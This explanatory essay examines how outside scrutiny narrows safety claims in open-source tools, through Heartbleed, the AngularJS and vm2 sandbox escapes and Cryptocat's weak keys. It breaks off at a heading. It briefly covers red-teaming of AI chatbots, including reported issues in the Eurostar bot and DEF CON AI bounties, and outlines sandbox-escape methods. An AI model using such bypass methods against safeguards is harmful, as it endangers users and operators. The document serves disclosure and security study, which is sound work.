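# How Outside Scrutiny Narrows Safety Claims in Open-Source AI Tools

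## What a safety claim says and how outsiders can test it

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Much of the software used to build and run AI is open source, including libraries that load models from files, frameworks that let a model run code or operate other programs, and scanners that search model files for hidden commands. Many of these tools include a safeguard, which is a part meant to prevent some harmful outcome. A safety claim is a public statement by a tool's publishers about what its safeguard prevents, and it may be as short as the word "safe" in a function's name.

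Users rely on safety claims because most of them lack the time and skill to check them. A developer who wants to open a file from a stranger reads one sentence in the documentation and decides. If that sentence overstates what the safeguard protects against, the developer runs a risk without knowing it, and the correction may have to come from someone outside the project who tried the safeguard and saw it fail. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, treats such correction as the way security claims ought to develop. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific theories develop through attempts to refute them, and Imre Lakatos extended the idea to mathematical proofs. Böhme extends it to security claims, where one flaw outweighs any number of tests that found nothing.

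### Where projects make claims, and who can change them

The broadest wording of a safety claim tends to appear in the launch post and in the README, the page visitors see first in a project's repository (the online store of its code and history). The documentation is usually more exact. Many projects also keep a security policy, often in a file named SECURITY.md, that explains what counts as a vulnerability and how to report one. The hosting site GitHub shows a link to this file whenever somebody opens an issue, a public note about a problem. GitHub's *Adding a security policy to your repository* asks projects to include only the supported versions and the way to report a vulnerability. A project can follow that advice fully without writing down a threat model, a statement of which attackers and attacks its safeguards should resist.

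A feature's name can also make a safety claim. From 2018, Google's Markup tool let Android users crop images. In 2023, as Böhme recounts, researchers found that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file, so a shared picture could still contain a credit card number that the user had cropped out. The word "crop" was itself the claim, so users could be misled even if no manual was wrong. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a loading option called "weights_only", which suggests that only a model's numbers will load. Developers can also mark the limits of a claim in the code. Under the vulnerability criteria of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, a function marked "@internal" is outside the product's supported security boundary, the barrier whose failure a project agrees to treat as a vulnerability.

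Anyone can suggest new wording for a file in the repository by opening a pull request, but only a maintainer, someone with authority over the project's code and documentation, can accept it. A launch post is usually on a company's own site, where outsiders cannot propose edits. Function names are even harder to change, because other people's programs call functions by name and stop working if the name disappears. Maintainers also have no control over sentences that tutorials or other projects have already copied.

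### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a project publishes a scanner that checks files before a user opens them, and its README promises that the scanner "catches all malicious files". To test this promise, an outsider needs to know which safeguard it concerns, what outcome the safeguard prevents, which attacker it works against, under what conditions, and what evidence supports it. The README gives only the safeguard and a vague idea of the outcome. A fuller version might read: "With its default settings, version 2 of the scanner flags files of the 20 kinds listed below before they can run commands on the user's computer, provided the sender cannot alter the scanner. The project tested 50 samples of each kind." Someone who reads only the short version has to guess these details, and could assume that the scanner catches every kind of malicious file, from any attacker, under any conditions.

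Even a claim backed by about the strongest evidence available can hold under narrower conditions than its wording suggests. The operating-system core seL4 has a mathematical proof that it controls the flow of information, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years after that proof, Böhme writes, the Spectre attack broke the confidentiality guarantee by exploiting small differences in processor timing. The proof was sound for its model of the machine, but the model did not include timing.

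With AI models, the first problem is establishing the intended behaviour. Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, argues in DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* that the public cannot red-team a model (attack it to find unknown faults) while the documents describing its purpose remain fragmented. He wants a flaw report to prove statistically that a protection breaks too easily in a situation within the model's scope, which is possible only after the developer has declared that scope.

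### Claimed and real coverage

Set notation makes the possible corrections easier to compare. Let K be the set of situations that the project says its safeguard covers, and G the set that it really covers. The claim is true if every situation in K is also in G. The overclaim is K − G, the situations that users have been given reason to think are safe but aren't.

Suppose researchers know of 20 kinds of malicious file and the scanner catches 18. Counting only known kinds, the overclaim consists of the two kinds the scanner misses. The project can close this gap by changing the code to catch them, which enlarges G, or by narrowing the claim to something like "catches the 18 kinds listed here", which shrinks K and leaves the scanner unchanged.

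| State of the project | Kinds claimed (K) | Kinds caught (G) | Overclaim (K − G) | Claimed and caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| After a code fix | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| After narrowing to a list | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| After withdrawing every claim | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A detection rate means little unless the claim says what kind of attacker it assumes. A scanner that catches 18 of 20 kinds of malicious file would stop 90% of them if the files arrived at random and every kind were equally common. But an attacker who can read the scanner's source code can pick one of the two kinds it misses and get through every time.

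The count also understates the gap, because the README's "all malicious files" includes kinds that nobody has described yet. The code fix closes the gap K − G only for the 20 known kinds, and a twenty-first would reopen it. If the README claimed only those 20 kinds, the claim would still hold after that discovery. Some fixes also enlarge G very little. If a researcher sends in one sample of a missed kind and the project blocks only that sample, nearly all of the gap remains. Böhme advises developers to repair their methods for the most general version of each counterexample.

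A single file in K − G refutes the claim, but no run of successes can prove an open-ended claim, because the next attack may be new. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) adds that a test can refute the claim that a measure is enough for security, but not the claim that it is necessary. Refuting the second claim would require a system that lacks the measure and will never come to harm, and nobody can observe that a system will never come to harm. Outsiders can therefore correct "this scanner is all you need", but they have no comparable way to correct "nobody is safe without this scanner".

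A project can eliminate its overclaim by withdrawing every claim, just as it can by fixing the code. If it writes "this scanner may miss any file", K is empty and the statement cannot be false, whatever the code does. The scanner still catches 18 kinds of file, but users cannot tell which, and outsiders have nothing to test. Herley cites Popper's remark that irrefutability is a vice in a theory, and it is also a vice in a README. Useful narrowing removes from K only what is not in G.

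### Readable code and the people who read it

Open code should make overclaims short-lived, since anyone can compare a claim with the program. Eric Raymond makes the classic argument for this in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He reasons that each additional tester brings different habits and tools, so a bug that baffles one person will be plain to another. According to Raymond, Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, qualified this by saying that one person finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

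One objection is that people do not necessarily read code just because they can. The usual example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of websites used to encrypt connections. The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in March 2012, and the project disclosed the flaw on 7 April 2014. The code did not check the length that the other party stated for a message, so it could send back up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, and think it likely that a code review would have caught the mistake. Thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, and according to Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, none of them took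 the time to review the code after its release. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Kerner 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*).

Heartbleed limits Raymond's argument more than it refutes it. Raymond had in mind co-developers who use each release heavily and report what breaks. Nothing broke for honest users of OpenSSL, because their requests stated their true length. Yet a Google employee and the security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently, on 21 March and 2 April 2014. Böhme calls security a function of incentive, so a system that nobody has reason to attack or report on may only appear secure. On this view, the number of people who could read the code matters less than the number who have a reason to look and somewhere to send what they find.

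### Routes for outside scrutiny

If a sentence is only too broad, an outsider can open a public issue or a pull request with better wording. An exploitable flaw should be reported privately, so that the maintainers have time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. On GitHub, anyone can file a private report if the project has turned that feature on. If it hasn't, the reporter follows the project's security policy or, if there is none, opens an issue that asks for a contact and leaves out the details. Once a fix exists, the maintainers can publish an advisory, which describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* accepts that a reporter may disclose the vulnerability without the maintainers if they don't respond or if they ask for too long a delay.

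Many flaws also receive a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160, and *The Heartbleed Bug*, Codenomicon's website on the flaw, asks readers not to use a duplicate number created because the flaw was discovered twice. Suppliers often assign the numbers for their own products, but if a supplier is unwilling or unreachable, the finder can apply to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that assigns numbers as a last resort.

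A project's claims can decide whether a flaw qualifies as a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as something that allows an "explicit or implicit security policy" to be violated. A physical attack, for instance, normally does not count unless the product has a feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against it. Default settings that behave in surprising, poorly documented ways should count, while widely known and well-documented ones may not. A project can therefore change which later reports qualify by narrowing its claims, but it cannot exclude every flaw this way because the policy violated may be implicit. Under another rule, which covers the invented scanner, evading an inherently imperfect detection technique should not, on its own, count as a vulnerability. A file that evades the scanner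 could therefore disprove the README's claim without qualifying for a CVE.

The remaining routes supply the attention that Heartbleed lacked. A bounty pays people who find flaws. At DEF CON 32, nearly 500 people took part in a bounty exercise on AI models, and the organisers paid $7,850 to 48 of them. The top earner had never heard of model evaluation before. An audit is a commissioned review by outside specialists, within a scope that they agree with the project. It can catch bugs that automated testing misses. Böhme mentions a one-line bug in Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions, which survived years of automated testing until somebody audited the code by hand. Academic researchers can test the assumptions behind a claim, as Bognar and colleagues did with two hardware designs that came with security proofs. They listed nine assumptions and showed how an attacker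 could exploit each one. Journalists and independent specialists can publish critiques without the project's permission. Foundations that host or fund open-source work can also review a project's claims, and they have some leverage because the project wants their support.

### How projects respond

A project that accepts a criticism can fix the code, narrow the claim or remove the feature, which takes the disputed situations out of both K and G. A project that does not accept the criticism can dispute or ignore it. Some responses combine these, and a fix can be incomplete. GitHub warns that projects sometimes repair a security flaw without marking the release as a security fix, so downstream users, the people and projects that rely on the tool, do not know they need to update.

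Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, an entry in the CVE catalogue can carry a "disputed" tag, temporarily or indefinitely, when the case for it does not demonstrably prove that a vulnerability exists. A CVE number alone is therefore not proof of a vulnerability, and critics sometimes overclaim. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners published what it called four security issues in the customer chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the firm had first tried to report them privately in mid-June, got no reply, and followed up by email and later through LinkedIn.

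A developer of Promptfoo, an open-source tool for red-teaming language models, who writes as mldangelo, objected that most of the four reported issues were not vulnerabilities. The developer argued that a vulnerability requires someone to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrated harm, and that the firm had not shown access to another customer's data or any unauthorised action. The developer accepted that the chatbot's display of unfiltered web code was a clear bug, but rated it minor. Judging by the published evidence, the objection is fair. The firm had identified a safeguard and a way around it, but the harmful outcome depended on abilities that the chatbot did not yet have.

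## AngularJS and vm2, two JavaScript sandboxes

Developers also disputed whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability in the case of AngularJS, Google's JavaScript framework for building web pages. Its developers maintained that their sandbox was not a security feature, but they repaired it whenever somebody broke it and eventually removed it. The maintainers of vm2, a library for running untrusted code on a server, did promise security. They discontinued the project in 2023, when they could no longer keep that promise, and it resumed two years later.

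### What the expression sandbox did

A developer using AngularJS writes a template, a page that contains expressions inside double curly braces. AngularJS evaluates each expression and shows the result, so "1+2" appears as 3. Expressions are meant to use only a small part of JavaScript, but this limit is hard to enforce because JavaScript objects give access to other objects. A short chain of them can lead from an ordinary piece of text to a function that turns any text into runnable code. The AngularJS sandbox inspected expressions and raised an error when one tried to use a forbidden name or object, such as the browser window.

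These checks mattered for security because of cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser as if the site had sent it. *AngularJS* (Winch, 2016), a post on the blog of the Java framework Spring, gives an example in which a server prints a visitor's username on a page and correctly neutralises any HTML in it. The page is safe until the developer adds AngularJS, which treats text inside double curly braces in the username as an expression and runs it. The sandbox blocks a simple malicious username but fails to block a more sophisticated one.

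Accounts of the sandbox's purpose differ. In *Angular 1.6* (2016), which announced the sandbox's removal, the AngularJS team explained that it had wanted to discourage developers from putting too much program logic into templates, and that a developer noticed the XSS problem only later. Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the security firm PortSwigger, gives a different order of events in *DOM based AngularJS sandbox escapes*. He writes that versions up to 1.1.5 had no sandbox and only confined expressions to a local object, and that the team wrote the first checks after Mario Heiderich of the firm Cure53 found a way out. A comment from the AngularJS source code, still present in the spin-off package angular-expressions, supports Heyes. It describes the technique as imperfect but gives the goal as "to prevent exploits against the expression language". Security was therefore part of the purpose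 at some point, even if the documentation later denied it.

### Breaks, patches and a confusing manual

Heyes lists who published a way around the limits in each range of versions:

| AngularJS versions | Researcher |
|---|---|
| 1.0.1–1.1.5 (before the sandbox) | Mario Heiderich |
| 1.2.0–1.2.18 | Jan Horn |
| 1.2.19–1.2.23 | Mathias Karlsson |
| 1.2.24–1.2.29 and 1.3.0–1.3.20 | Gareth Heyes |
| 1.4.0–1.4.5 | Gareth Heyes |
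| 1.4.5–1.5.8 | Gareth Heyes and Ian Hickey |

The checks were mainly lists of forbidden names and objects. After Horn's escape, the team added more names and a check on the objects themselves, and researchers looked for escapes that the lists missed. One of Heyes's escapes passed a forbidden name in a form that the check did not recognise. Another altered a built-in text function that the sandbox's checks depended on. PortSwigger (2016) published an escape of this second kind on 27 January 2016. It worked on all modern versions and was then the only publicly known escape for version 1.3.1 or later. The team patched it in 1.5.0, but a variant worked up to 1.5.8.

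Winch summarised the new escape a day later and wrote that the sandbox was "not intended to provide security", "despite appearing in the security section" of the manual. The version 1.4 guide, AngularJS's *Security*, begins by introducing some of the framework's "security features", and its first heading is "Expression Sandboxing". The first sentence of that section states that the sandbox does not exist for security reasons, so a developer who only skimmed the headings would have been misled. On 24 February 2016 the AngularJS team added advice to the guide to install "security-centric patches" quickly, and by September that advice stood directly above the section on the sandbox.

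Google's bug bounty staff set out the official position in *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass*. They did not treat a sandbox escape as a vulnerability, although they acknowledged that the AngularJS team had patched every one so far. They argued that even a perfect sandbox could not be a security boundary, because an attacker who can run an expression can already reach the data that the template uses and change how the application behaves. A researcher who found a Google application running a visitor's text as an expression could therefore report it as XSS without first escaping the sandbox. The staff did consider the framework's HTML sanitiser, which cleans user-supplied HTML, a security boundary, and they asked for reports of ways around it.

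### Removal in version 1.6

The team announced in September 2016 that it would delete the sandbox, mainly because developers kept relying on it for protection that it could not give. It blamed its own patches, which it wrote "sent the wrong message to developers". Removing the sandbox also made AngularJS parse complex expressions about 14% faster in the team's benchmark and shrank the compressed library by 734 bytes. The change, AngularJS's *refactor($parse): remove Angular expression sandbox*, added 66 lines and deleted 1,222. Version 1.6.0 came out on 8 December 2016, and its release notes, AngularJS's *1.6.0 rainbow-tsunami* (2016), listed the removal under "Security Related".

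After removing the sandbox, the team also corrected the documentation. In the guide to expressions, they changed the claim that expressions "do not have access to global variables" to say only that they lack "direct access". In the security guide, they replaced the section on sandboxing with a warning that an attacker who controls templates or expressions can exploit the application "regardless of the version". Below it they listed the ways this can happen, such as building templates on the server from users' text or letting users supply the rule a page uses to sort a list. According to the AngularJS guide, the old sandbox "reduced the surface area of the vulnerability but never removed it".

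That sentence is hard to reconcile with the opening of the announcement, where the team wrote that removal "does not change the security surface" of applications. If the sandbox reduced exposure at all, deleting it increased exposure for any application that was already running visitors' text as expressions. The guide's version is more accurate, and the announcement repeats it further down.

After AngularJS removed its sandbox, the sandbox remained in software that had copied it. Attackers could still escape the one in angular-expressions, a package that offers the expression language separately, in 2024, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Angular-Expressions package*. An earlier flaw, from 2021, let an attacker run any JavaScript on a server that passed users' text to the package. The advisory on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, lists the removal of Angular's sandbox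 as a reference.

### vm2 and the word "Securely!"

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers, and some applications need it to run code written by strangers. Patrik Simek started vm2 for this purpose in 2014. Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* reports that more than 200,000 projects on GitHub used it by 2023. Its registry page, npm's *vm2*, claimed that it ran untrusted code "securely" in a sandbox.

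vm2 runs the untrusted code inside the application's own process, as the Python interpreter in the AI agent library smolagents also does. This keeps it fast and lets the two sides exchange objects easily. Whenever an object crosses from one side to the other, vm2 wraps it in a proxy, a stand-in that inspects each request. The README demonstrates that a single line of code escapes Node's built-in equivalent and that vm2 stops the same line, so the library did improve on what Node offered. But the proxies have to cover every path between objects in a language that has a great many of them, and one uncovered path gives an attacker whatever the application can reach, including the commands of the machine it runs on.

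Researchers kept finding such paths. In *Popular server-side JavaScript security sandbox “vm2” patches remote execution hole*, Ducklin described a 2023 hole as similar but not identical to one from the year before. The release notes for versions 3.9.17 and 3.9.18, in vm2's *Releases*, credit fixes to SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab and Takeshi Kaneko of GMO Cybersecurity. The project was less organized than its importance required. In a GitHub discussion of vm2, a user asked the maintainers to create a security policy with a reporting address and to document their security fixes so that outsiders could follow them.

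### Discontinuation in 2023

On 23 May 2023 Lee reported flaws that the maintainers could not repair. XmiliaH, a pseudonymous developer who had maintained vm2 for four years, explained in vm2's *Discontinued* that a fix would mean changing the whole sandboxing strategy. Simek announced the project's end on 11 July, according to Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning*. In a letter to users he blamed the growing complexity of Node and an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and added that this was not an isolated issue. XmiliaH blamed a more specific technical problem, that Node intercepts some calls the underlying language engine should handle, and said nobody on the project had looked into those cases. When a user called this crazy, XmiliaH replied that their time was limited.

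Lee wanted a CVE or a registry warning published before any details, so that automated scanners would alert the affected projects. Simek then published both and agreed with Lee to withhold the demonstration code for 28 days, though the Belgian agency's warning gives 5 September as the earliest date for its release.

They took less care over the README. Simek put a notice at the top that vm2 "should not be used for production!" and struck out the word "Securely!" in the old text below. But in the copy that Ecosyste.ms' *vm2* preserves, the old feature list still includes the claims that vm2 runs untrusted code securely and is "immune to all known methods of attacks". Near the bottom of the same page, the known issues include security problems that let code bypass the sandbox.

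### The revival and the vulnerabilities of 2026

Development of vm2 resumed in late October 2025 with commits marked "Resurrection", and version 3.10 followed. *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, from heise online, describes the return but gives no motive for it. The first serious escape from the revived library became public on 26 January 2026, and OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The library had filtered one form of a feature for delayed tasks but not a closely related one. Version 3.10.2 fixed this, and within days 3.10.3 added more fixes against escapes.

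In May, Simek published advisories for thirteen critical vulnerabilities, according to CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026). One was a full escape from version 3.10.4 that worked only on Node 25, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026). Another concerned an escape that the project had disclosed when it closed in 2023. The revived project had issued a fix, but Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24120* records that attackers could bypass it until version 3.10.5. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting vm2 package* (2026) credits the discovery of this bypass to XmiliaH, the former maintainer who had judged the 2023 flaws beyond repair.

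The README of the revived vm2 is far more candid than the old one. It opens with a long disclaimer and advises anyone running code from completely untrusted sources to choose stronger isolation, such as a separate process or a container. However, it still includes parts of the old promise further down.

| Stage of vm2 | Main warning | Promises on the same page |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | None beside the main promise | Runs untrusted code "Securely!" |
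| After the discontinuation | Do not use in production | Runs untrusted code "securely"; "immune to all known methods of attacks" |
| Revival, in 2026 | New bypasses are likely; vm2 should not be the only defence | Runs untrusted code "securely"; "prevents sandbox escapes" |

The maintainers have dropped the claim of immunity and now promise active maintenance with patches for known escapes, a promise they can keep. The line about preventing escapes is harder to defend because it contradicts the disclaimer at the top of the page. It introduces advice on hardening, where the maintainers wanted to distinguish escapes from attacks that only exhaust memory or crash the program.

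### Removal, abandonment and revival compared

The AngularJS team could remove its sandbox because applications worked without it. vm2 is only a sandbox, so Simek could not remove the faulty part and keep the rest. A project can correct a faulty safeguard by removing it only if the safeguard is an extra.

When the AngularJS maintainers removed the sandbox, they also told developers to keep users' text out of templates and expressions, which developers could do. People who depended on vm2 had no similar remedy, because they used it to run untrusted code. When its maintainers abandoned vm2, they withdrew the promise of safety, but users still had the same code, no more fixes were coming, and a date had been set for publishing the attack. In the discussion of the closure, some users asked whether they could block particular words in the untrusted code, and were told that attackers had many other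 ways to make the same calls. Another user wanted a wrapper that would make the recommended replacement, isolated-vm, work like vm2.

The revival helped projects that had never migrated, because vm2 was being patched again. It did not fix the problem that Simek had given as his reason for stopping. vm2 still runs sandboxed code in the application's own process, and Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* compares the maintainers' work to playing whack-a-mole. The 2026 escapes support Simek's 2023 diagnosis more than the decision to revive the project. The disclaimer does reduce the harm if people read it before they reach the feature list.

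Recommending a replacement is also a safety claim. In his farewell letter, Simek described the approach of isolated-vm as "equally effective", which was a strange recommendation because he had just declared his own approach broken. isolated-vm has a stronger design, which gives untrusted code its own memory within the language engine. But on 20 August 2026 Staicu (2026), in *GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4*, disclosed a critical flaw that let code escape from isolated-vm as well. The library has more than a million downloads a week, and AI projects such as the automation tool n8n use it.

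### Whether the patches implied a guarantee

The AngularJS team concluded that repairing every break had led people to believe the breaks mattered, despite its written denials that the sandbox was a security feature. People outside the project did treat the patches as security fixes. mustache-security, a project begun in August 2013 to rate JavaScript frameworks, failed AngularJS 1.0.8 on whether it isolated expressions well and passed version 1.2.0, which contained the first patch. The maintainer of the AngularJS package for Debian, a Linux distribution, filed version 1.5.9 as an urgent release "with security fixes", and the fixes listed include a new restriction on expressions. After AngularJS removed the sandbox, TutorialEdge's *Most Important Changes to AngularJS in 1.6* said that it "was intended to be a security feature".

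None of this isolates the effect of patching, because the word "sandbox" and the section's place in the security guide also suggested protection. The Debian entry is the best evidence that patching had an effect, because a packager applied the security label to the patches themselves. Patching probably strengthened a belief that the name and the guide had already created.

Frequent patches can also erode trust. In the discussion of vm2's closure, one user recalled telling colleagues that the library was notorious for critical security problems. Another asked how so many flaws could appear after years of work. The same fixes had convinced the first user that vm2 was weak, while the second seemed to think they had left few flaws to find. vm2's maintainers had promised security, so their patches were consistent with that promise. The AngularJS patches did more damage because they contradicted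 what the team had written. The team could have kept patching and labelled each fix in the release notes as a convenience that did not imply protection against attackers.

### The case for an imperfect sandbox

The argument for keeping the AngularJS sandbox is that even an imperfect obstacle can stop some attackers. No escape for version 1.3.1 or later was public until January 2016, so attackers had to find their own. Black Duck, a software security firm that supported removing the sandbox, found one place where it may have prevented real attacks. The published escapes for recent versions relied on a function that is not available when AngularJS sorts a list, so they failed if the attacker's text was used as the sorting rule. Heyes later escaped the sandbox in that case too, in the Chrome browser, for versions up to 1.5.8. He could not do the same in 1.5.11, but he found another way to escape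 the sandbox in that version.

But the sandbox also encouraged developers to rely on it. Veracode urged those who thought "I'm protected" because of the sandbox not to relax their other precautions. In a rough model, the sandbox stops a share s of otherwise successful attacks, while developers' trust in it increases the number of exploitable places by a proportion r. The number of successful attacks is then multiplied by (1 + r)(1 − s), so the sandbox helps only while r is smaller than s/(1 − s). If it stops 20% of attacks, it does more harm than good once misplaced trust increases the number of exploitable places by more than 25%. The AngularJS team published no estimate of either number, but each public escape lowered s, and by the team's own account the patches raised r.

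A sandbox that serves only as an obstacle is easier to justify when its users do not rely on it alone. One vm2 user in the 2023 discussion already ran the library inside a separate process with other restrictions, and the README now recommends this kind of layering. The README also describes vm2 as suitable for code from "a relatively trusted source", such as plugins written by developers the application's owners have vetted.

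## Cryptocat and public criticism of an encrypted chat tool

Misplaced trust in Cryptocat, an open-source program for encrypted chat, could have worse consequences than a compromised website, because some of its users were activists and journalists whose governments might want to read their messages. Nadim Kobeissi, a Lebanese-born student in Montreal, began developing Cryptocat in 2011. It was advertised as end-to-end encrypted, meaning that the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Other programs already offered this, but people had to install and learn them, while Cryptocat's users could open a web page and start typing.

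### Press praise in 2012

Cryptocat's README from early 2012 offered "strongly encrypted, secure communications" but told people in "extreme, life-threatening situations" not to use the tool. It recommended installed versions, such as a Chrome app, and said the web page was "for convenience and for demonstrations". But visitors to the project's site got the web page by default.

Journalists gave the promise much more space than the warning. Cryptocat won a prize at a Wall Street Journal programming event in April 2012, and The New York Times profiled Kobeissi days later. On 27 July, Wired ran a profile by Quinn Norton headlined "This Cute Chat Site Could Save Your Life and Help Overthrow Your Government". In *Crypto.Cat*, on the site Truthdig, Kelly repeated the profile's claim that people anywhere could now talk "without fear of online snooping". The same passage quotes Kobeissi saying that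 having nothing to install "increases security", the opposite of what his README advised.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian replied on 30 July in *Tech journalists* (Soghoian, 2012), where he counted how far readers had to go to find the caveats. The Times waited until the tenth of 16 paragraphs to report that Cryptocat was not ready for life-and-death situations. Norton called it an experiment only in paragraph 27, and mentioned security specialists' criticism without quoting any of it. Soghoian thought this reckless because the article recommended Cryptocat to people who had no patience for instructions and were unlikely to read that far.

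Soghoian compared the coverage of Cryptocat to that of Haystack, a tool meant to get Iranians past their government's internet filters. Newspapers celebrated Haystack in 2009 before any independent specialist had examined it. When one did, the results were so bad that the lead developer resigned and the project closed. Soghoian stressed that Cryptocat was different, an "interesting" tool by someone who "means well", but he objected that reporters had again praised a security tool without asking anyone qualified to test it.

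One journalist admitted in a comment under the essay to writing about Cryptocat without consulting a second security analyst. Jon Matonis had written in Forbes that its chats were "not subject to commercial or government surveillance". He replied that his article had included disclaimers and said he had since published an update.

### Encryption code from a web server

The technical objection was that, on each visit to the web version, Cryptocat's server sent the browser a fresh copy of the program that created the keys and encrypted the messages. Anyone who controlled the server could therefore send a chosen user an altered program that leaked everything the user typed. An attacker on the network could do the same by tampering with the download, which Soghoian considered trivial against users of Internet Explorer or Safari. Reading the published source code would not reveal such an attack,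 because the victim would be running different code.

Schneier (2012) reprinted an explanation by Patrick Ball, chief scientist of the human rights technology group Benetech. Ball called this design "host-based security" and concluded that in practice Cryptocat was "no more secure than Yahoo chat". The danger had already proved real at the email service Hushmail. Hushmail had advertised that not even its own employees could read customers' mail, but in 2007 Wired reported that a Canadian court had forced the company to obtain decrypted messages through its web version. According to Benetech's *There Are No Online Security Shortcuts for Human Rights* (2012), Ball wrote the explanation after a Wired editor defended the profile and endorsed Hushmail for dissidents in the Middle East. Wired also published Ball's rebuttal.

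Kobeissi usually answered the objection by pointing to the Chrome version, which loaded its code from the user's own computer and used the server only to find other users and relay encrypted messages. Soghoian replied that this version lacked Cryptocat's most publicised feature, which was that users had nothing to install. The press had described a single tool that offered both this convenience and protection from a malicious server, but each version offered only one.

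### The browser extension and the warnings

On 28 July, the day after the Wired profile appeared, Kobeissi announced that version 2 would run only as a browser extension, a small program that users install once. Soghoian wrote that Kobeissi had "made the right choice". The announcement came two days before Soghoian's essay, so the credit belongs mainly to the specialists who had been pressing Kobeissi for weeks, mostly on Twitter.

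The extension solved the delivery problem but still ran inside the browser. In *Here come encryption apps* (2013), the cryptographer Matthew Green compared running security-critical code in a browser to having surgery in a hospital that doubles as a sardine cannery.

The project also made its warnings more prominent. Cryptocat's *Changelog* records that "usage tips and warnings" appeared on the sign-in screen on 23 January 2013. A week later the developers had translated them into every language the program offered except Tibetan, Korean, Latvian and Urdu. They updated those four translations in early February.

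### Weak keys in group chats

On 4 July 2013 the security researcher Steve Thomas published a program that could break the encryption of Cryptocat's group chats. Each participant's copy of Cryptocat picked a secret number, the private key, and used it to compute a public key to send to the others. The fewer private keys an attacker has to consider, the easier the encryption is to break.

The code that computed the public key was written to take 17 numbers, each with 32,768 possible values. Because of a programming error, it received a string of decimal digits and used each digit as one of the numbers. That left ten possible values for each of the first 16 numbers and, because of a rule about the key's format, two for the last. There were therefore 2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, or about 2⁵⁴, instead of the roughly 2²⁵¹ for a sound key of this kind.

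An attacker could avoid trying every key by using the well-known meet-in-the-middle attack, which stores one set of partial results and looks for a match in another. This reduces the work to roughly the square root of the number of keys, here about 140 million steps, or 2²⁷. Caudill (2013), in *Do one thing right*, called the result "just slightly more secure than a paper bag". According to Dark Reading's *Encrypted IM tool vulnerable to eavesdropping*, Thomas's program needed about a day of preparation and could then break any vulnerable key in a few minutes.

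Thomas's figures show how the strength of the keys changed as the developers changed the code:

| Date of the code change | Possible private keys | Steps with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2012 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁷ |
| 19 April 2013 | 2¹⁰³ | 2⁵² |
| 3 June 2013 | 2²¹⁰ | 2¹⁰⁵ |

Governments and large companies could still attack the April version. Thomas estimated that an attack would take 1,000 computer-years of preparation and 40 petabytes of storage.

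The attacker also needed the encrypted messages, which travelled to Cryptocat's server over an ordinary secure web connection. The project called this "a small layer of protection". Thomas agreed that it helped, but pointed out that it made the privacy of group chats depend on the server's operators and their key. The extension was meant to free users from that dependence.

### Seven months or twenty

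In a reply that the forum user zygotb copied in full, Kobeissi put the vulnerable period at "approximately seven months", from version 2.0 until version 2.0.42. Thomas told users to assume that outsiders had read any group chat between 17 October 2011 and 15 June 2013, a period of 20 months. He included an earlier, less severe weakness in version 1 and counted until Mozilla approved a Firefox version with adequate keys.

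Thomas's end date is better. The changelog dates version 2.0.42 to 19 April 2013, but according to the same entry, the developers would hold the release back until Mozilla and Apple had reviewed it. Users therefore kept chatting with weak keys after the project's seven-month period ended, and the April fix was itself inadequate.

The two also disagreed about which fault Thomas had reported. Kobeissi said it was the one fixed in version 2.0.42. Thomas said he had reported in June that the repaired keys were still too short, and had found the older and worse fault while reading the project's history. Thomas's account fits the dates better, because Kobeissi wrote on 4 July that the report had arrived "a few weeks ago", when version 2.0.42 was already 11 weeks old.

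The project had lengthened its keys after a private report, before Thomas published, but it had told users very little. In April its changelog listed a bug that "could partially weaken the security" of group messages. The project described the damage accurately only once a working attack was public. On 4 July Kobeissi called the flaw a "critical security bug", warned that past conversations were probably vulnerable, and apologised "unreservedly". Within days the project announced a "more visible warning" about Cryptocat's "experimental status" and described the tool on its website as "not a magic bullet".

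INCIBE's *CVE-2013-2257* (2019) dates the fault's publication in the CVE catalogue to 4 November 2019, nine months after the project shut down permanently. In late 2013 a new version weakened group-chat keys again, though only moderately. With Thomas's help the developers fixed the problem within six days, and this time they labelled the changelog entry "Security fix" and stated what had gone wrong and for how long.

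### What the auditors found and missed

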